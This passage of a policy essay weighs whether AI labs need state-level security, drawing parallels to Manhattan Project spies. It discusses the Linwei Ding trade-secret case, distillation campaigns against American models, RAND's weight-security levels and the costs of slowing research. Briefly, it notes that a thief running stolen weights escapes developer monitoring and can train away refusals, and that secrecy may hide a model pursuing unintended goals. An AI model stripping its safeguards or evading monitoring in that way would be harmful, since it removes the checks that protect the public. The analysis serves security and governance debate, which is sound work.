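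In all the models, hostility raises the risk, and spying causes hostility. The discovery of Alan Nunn May's espionage in 1946 may have reduced the chance that governments would hand control of nuclear weapons to international institutions. The study concludes that espionage is probably harmful on balance, even if narrowing the gap sometimes helps. This argument is strongest for spying that is discovered, because undiscovered spying can narrow the gap without increasing hostility. One reader of the study also objected that a project with no information about its rivals cannot know it is ahead, and may cut its spending on safety in case it is behind.

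### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who was later tried for theft, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes in *Situational Awareness*, describes Ding pasting data from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them.

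While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Aschenbrenner thinks Ding got caught only because he was so careless about these businesses.

The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, and some contained chip blueprints. They did not include any model weights. Their closest counterpart in the Manhattan Project is the Oak Ridge plant designs that Russell McNutt gave the Soviet Union, which also concerned production.

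In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stood, although the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

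On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed. In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups.

Fuchs was sentenced to 14 years in prison. The espionage study had suggested that money would motivate AI spies more than it did the atomic spies because penalties are lighter in private industry, and Ding's attempt to launch a business is consistent with that. His case also supports the part of premise 3 about weak protection, at least for 2022 and 2023. Ding, an engineer, used a note-taking app to take thousands of pages from the company that Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security of any AI lab.

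### Distillation

Chinese labs can also learn from American models by asking them questions and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate in itself, but accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of violating the company's terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

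Anthropic later attributed a much larger number of exchanges, more than 151 million between May and July 2026, to Alibaba alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. On 8 September three American security agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes their claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development work.

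China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times.

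Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so evidence from Chinese sources is useful. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The practice is therefore well established, but it is less clear whether it counts as theft, because distillation itself is not illegal and the complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

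Distillation gives a rival less than either weights or algorithmic secrets would. The rival gets the model's answers but not the methods used to build the model, and Guyot (2026), in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, notes that the savings do not make up for a shortage of computing power. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrases the White House official Michael Kratsios as saying only that the resulting models "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A lab can also restrict distillation by itself. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent.

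### The 2024 forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within two years. Ding's case does not support that prediction, because he took the files before Aschenbrenner made it, the files concerned infrastructure, and prosecutors failed to prove that he meant to help the Chinese state.

Distillation is closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted. It grew during those two years, perhaps with the Chinese government's knowledge, and gave Chinese companies some of the benefit of American research. But the companies got that benefit by querying models already on sale. "Lock Down the Labs" does not discuss that possibility, and his forecast was about unpublished methods.

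The size of the American lead could not show how much China had gained from theft. Aschenbrenner thought stolen algorithms were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, but a Chinese lab might also keep up through distillation, published research or its own discoveries.

Aschenbrenner may still turn out to be right. Fuchs spied for about seven years before anyone identified him, and the public learned about Hall only in 1995, half a century after he gave away the bomb design. If a spy took a lab's training methods in 2025, there might well be no public sign of it by December 2026. But the absence of a sign is also what we would expect if no theft had happened, so it does not support his firm prediction, which remains unproven. His more cautious statement, that the labs "may well" supply China with the breakthroughs, is easier to defend, since Ding's success shows how little skill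 a theft could require.

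## Whether state-level security is the right answer

The Manhattan Project already had state-level security, and Fuchs and Hall still gave the Soviet Union the implosion design. Their case seems to count against premise 5, which holds that such security would cut theft enough to justify its cost. Defenders of the premise can reply that the project was guarding against a different country, that its vetting was poor, or that security only needs to delay a thief.

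Wartime security kept out Germany, the foreign country it was most concerned about, so a lab guarding against China today would at least be watching the right country. But the success against Germany is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the project's physicists had fled the Nazis and Germany had few people to recruit. The Soviet Union had sympathisers among educated people all over the world. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats such widespread sympathy as unusual and expects AI spies to be motivated more by nationalism, money or a belief that software should be open to everyone. Nationalism has already motivated one major nuclear spy, A. Q. Khan, who worked for Pakistan.

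Vetting has improved since officials cleared Fuchs four times despite having a report of his Communist Party membership on file. According to AI Frontiers, an American background check can now take months or years and may include a polygraph test and interviews with friends. Vetting still misses people, though, and Nevo gave 80,000 Hours the example of Ana Montes, who openly criticised American policy in Central America while she had a clerical job at the Department of Justice. Cuban intelligence recruited her, and from 1985 to 2001 she passed it secrets from inside the US intelligence community, including the identities of undercover officers.

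The argument that security can delay a rival is more promising for AI than it was for the bomb, because stolen weights go out of date and a few months may matter. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that labs only have to stay ahead of whatever effort China is making at the time, which he thought was still well short of full strength. The Manhattan Project offers little support for this argument, since Soviet spies were delivering its secrets before anyone had tested a bomb. Anyone who makes the argument has to show that modern security works better.

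### What the proposals involve

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and set out five levels of protection for model weights. SL1 is meant for amateurs, and SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice. Neither covers insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at SL2. The higher levels do:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
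|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them harder, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

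RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that prioritized the theft. If the pessimists are right, premise 5 fails for the attacker Aschenbrenner fears most.

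Aschenbrenner recommends RAND's report and lists the security measures he thinks AGI will require. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and guards and fortifications like those of the most secure military bases. He would protect the computers that run finished models as heavily as those that train them. All research staff would work in the sealed rooms that governments use for highly classified material, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He thinks this would take years to build, so work would have to start well before the weights became critical.

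Nevo would apply the strictest rules to far fewer people. He told AI Frontiers that a government AI project would need SL5 only if stopping states' top-priority operations was critical. Even then, the rules would affect only small groups, because most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights.

The two men differ partly because they want to protect different things. RAND's report sets security levels for model weights and leaves other secrets out of scope. It explains that a model's architecture is harder to protect because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. Aschenbrenner also wants to protect algorithmic secrets. Researchers need to know at least some of these to do their jobs, so his plan puts the whole research staff behind locked doors.

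### Where the labs stand in 2026

In December, the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said this is "well below" what they need to defend against China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The warning came soon after US officials revealed that both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards.

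Anthropic disputed RAND's assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report, where it described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

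The labs have become more careful about their own staff since 2024, when Aschenbrenner found almost no background checks or internal barriers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI hiring from the CIA and walling off parts of its offices, and Anthropic recruiting former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try.

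Access controls still fail. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers were using its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, for work they had not been assigned. The access had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of discovering it, and nobody took any model weights.

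The US government has mostly warned and advised the companies. Its security agencies published an advisory about distillation in September. A month earlier, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as ad hoc. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs should "be required to do a lot more". *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that lab security should not be a private business decision.

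KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, in which its model found flaws in highly secure government computers. The result suggests that a state takeover would not by itself make a lab safe, although Aschenbrenner's proposed measures also include regular testing of this kind.

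### What would have stopped Fuchs

Fuchs had permission to see what he gave away, and he acted from conviction. Network defences would not have caught him. They can stop an employee from copying a very large file of model weights, but Fuchs passed on designs he understood, and a researcher could pass on a training method in the same way.

For weights, reducing the number of people with access helps a great deal. Nevo imagines a lab that gives 50 employees full access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't steal the weights. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). With ten employees, it is about 18 percent. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98 percent sure of each.

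Requiring two people to act together also helps, and the National Security Agency adopted such a rule after Snowden's leaks. By Nevo's figures, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least two of the 50 people would be willing to steal, and they would still have to find each other. But a two-person rule cannot stop someone from describing a method from memory.

Protecting knowledge of that kind depends on choosing and watching people. Strict vetting would probably have excluded Fuchs. It might also have excluded Hall, since he was a communist who had been a labour organiser at college. But it would also have excluded many physicists who never spied.

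Colleagues can also help. Nevo says that people close to a compromised employee often suspect something, and that labs should teach staff what to look for and encourage them to report it. Fuchs would have been hard to detect this way. In his confession, he described dividing his mind so that one part could be at ease with his friends while the other spied on them.

The Venona decrypts eventually exposed Fuchs, and a company could not have produced them. His case is therefore a better argument for sharing government intelligence with labs than for putting soldiers around data centres. Rosen has called for something similar, saying the labs would benefit from classified threat assessments. But such intelligence may come too late, as it did with Fuchs, or be too secret to use in court, as it was with Hall.

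### The price of going slower

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow research but argues that a 10 percent slowdown would be worth it. He reasons that the United States would keep 90 percent of its rate of progress as a national advantage, rather than have no advantage because China had stolen everything. This comparison assumes that theft is certain without the new measures and impossible with them.

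Whether security measures increase a lab's expected lead depends heavily on the probability of theft with and without them. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of a rival and adopts measures that slow it by 10 percent for two years. It loses 2.4 months, which leaves a lead of 9.6 months. Suppose also that, without the measures, there is a 50 percent chance that a theft eliminates the whole lead. The expected lead is then 6 months without the measures and 9.6 × (1 − *p*) months with them, where *p* is the remaining chance of theft. The measures increase the expected lead only if *p* is below 37.5 percent.

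The example assumes that the rival keeps its own pace unless it steals the secrets, that every month of lead is worth the same, and that security has no other costs. Changing one figure at a time gives very different thresholds:

| Change to the example | The risk of theft must fall from 50% to below |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| The lab starts 24 months ahead | 44.4% |
| The lab starts 6 months ahead | 16.7% |
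| Theft wipes out only half the lead | 12.5% |
| The slowdown is 25% | No reduction is enough |

Security is therefore easiest to justify for a lab with a long lead and a high risk of theft. If the risk without the measures were 90 percent, cutting it to just under 87.5 percent would be enough to justify them. For a lab only six months ahead, the measures would have to work much better. A 25 percent slowdown would harm the lab in the original example as much as the theft it was trying to prevent.

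The assumption that every month of lead counts equally may be unfair to Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead partly so that the leader can pause for about six months of safety work. A lab that wanted only those six months could accept the slowdown in the original example, because it would still have a lead of 9.6 months. Any reduction in theft would then justify the slowdown.

Aschenbrenner uses the 10 percent slowdown as an illustration, and nobody has established that the figure is right. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the drawbacks of measures that hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that labs could ease the conflict between security and productivity by letting staff use the weights through software that prevents copying.

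Commercial competition also discourages labs from tightening security. A lab that slowed down alone to do so would fall behind its American competitors, even if the country would be better off with every lab secure. This is Aschenbrenner's best argument for government involvement, because a rule that applied to all the labs would remove much of that disadvantage. He adds that labs that tighten security gradually will lose less time than those that have to do it all at once in a crisis.

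### Foreign-born researchers

Strict vetting could drive away people the labs need. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy. He went on to build missile systems for China.

AI labs have more to lose from this mistake than most employers. By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. Less careful competitors could then hire the people that stricter labs reject, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that background checks carry this risk.

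Nevo's narrower approach answers part of this objection, since a lab could reserve its most intrusive checks for the few people who handle weights. It helps less with algorithmic secrets, which more people need to know. The atomic spy cases also show that nationality is a poor test of loyalty. Fuchs was a foreigner, but the spies Hall and Greenglass were Americans, and Fermi, Szilard and Peierls were foreigners who stayed loyal.

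### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrecy tends to outlast the reason for it. Wellerstein warns other scientific fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", and that controls may not stop a technology from spreading. He thinks secrecy could still be justified if others are unlikely to discover the information independently, its possible harms are large compared with its benefits, and controls can work.

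Frontier weights fit those conditions better than algorithmic secrets. Nobody will independently produce a model's exact weights, and training a comparable model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but other researchers may well find the same training method. Controls on weights could therefore be strict and long-lasting, while controls on methods would need regular review because some would soon protect things that rivals already knew.

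Secrecy can also hide dangers from people who might have noticed them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that this happened early in the Cold War, when the United States built a large hydrogen bomb arsenal without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it. With AI, outsiders might not learn that a model was pursuing goals its developers had not intended. A discovery about making models safer might also stay inside one lab.

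Labs can protect weights and still publish safety test results and report incidents, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the contractors' misuse of its models. A government project might classify such an incident, and lawmakers have already complained about the administration's secret work with companies. If states take a larger role, they will need to give independent inspectors access to information withheld from the public.

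### Whether the national-security argument feeds the race

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics think the way he argues for security is dangerous. They say governments that see AI mainly as a contest for national survival will race even if no rival is close, and will find it hard to slow down or cooperate. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. On this view, Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use it to improve safety is unrealistic, because the institutions that won the lead would not want to give it up.

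The critics draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2023 examined ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that international efforts tended to fail when the great powers put national security ahead of the danger to everyone. The effort to protect the ozone layer was one of the successes. Ten cases is a small sample, and the threats differed in ways that could explain the results. For example, replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was far easier than giving up nuclear weapons.

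This objection is much stronger against a secret government project to win the race than against better security at the labs. The critics accept that governments could improve cybersecurity and restrict the spread of weights through ordinary regulation. The race also does not depend entirely on Aschenbrenner's rhetoric, since companies were competing before he wrote, and spying makes rivals more hostile whatever anyone calls it. But he does little to show that cooperation would fail. He dismisses a pause in development in a few words, although a pause would remove much of the need for the lead he wants to protect.

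### Security for people who have no side in the race

Someone who doesn't care whether the United States or China leads in AI can still want labs to protect their weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. A thief who runs a stolen copy escapes the monitoring and can remove the refusals with further training. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that he worries most about this kind of abuse of stolen models. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it makes little difference that its developer has a better one a few months later.

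Preventing this does not require a lab to withstand everything China could do. SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly not quite reached, is meant to stop criminals and terrorist organisations, so reaching it would help. Stopping a hostile state with a record of reckless behaviour would require SL4 or higher. The argument applies equally to Chinese labs, which gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to want each other's dangerous models kept secure.

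RAND notes that protecting copies of a model is pointless once its developer has released the weights publicly, so securing one lab's weights does little good if another lab publishes an equally dangerous model. The argument for securing weights is also a weaker reason to keep methods secret, since few terrorists or criminals have the computing power to use them.
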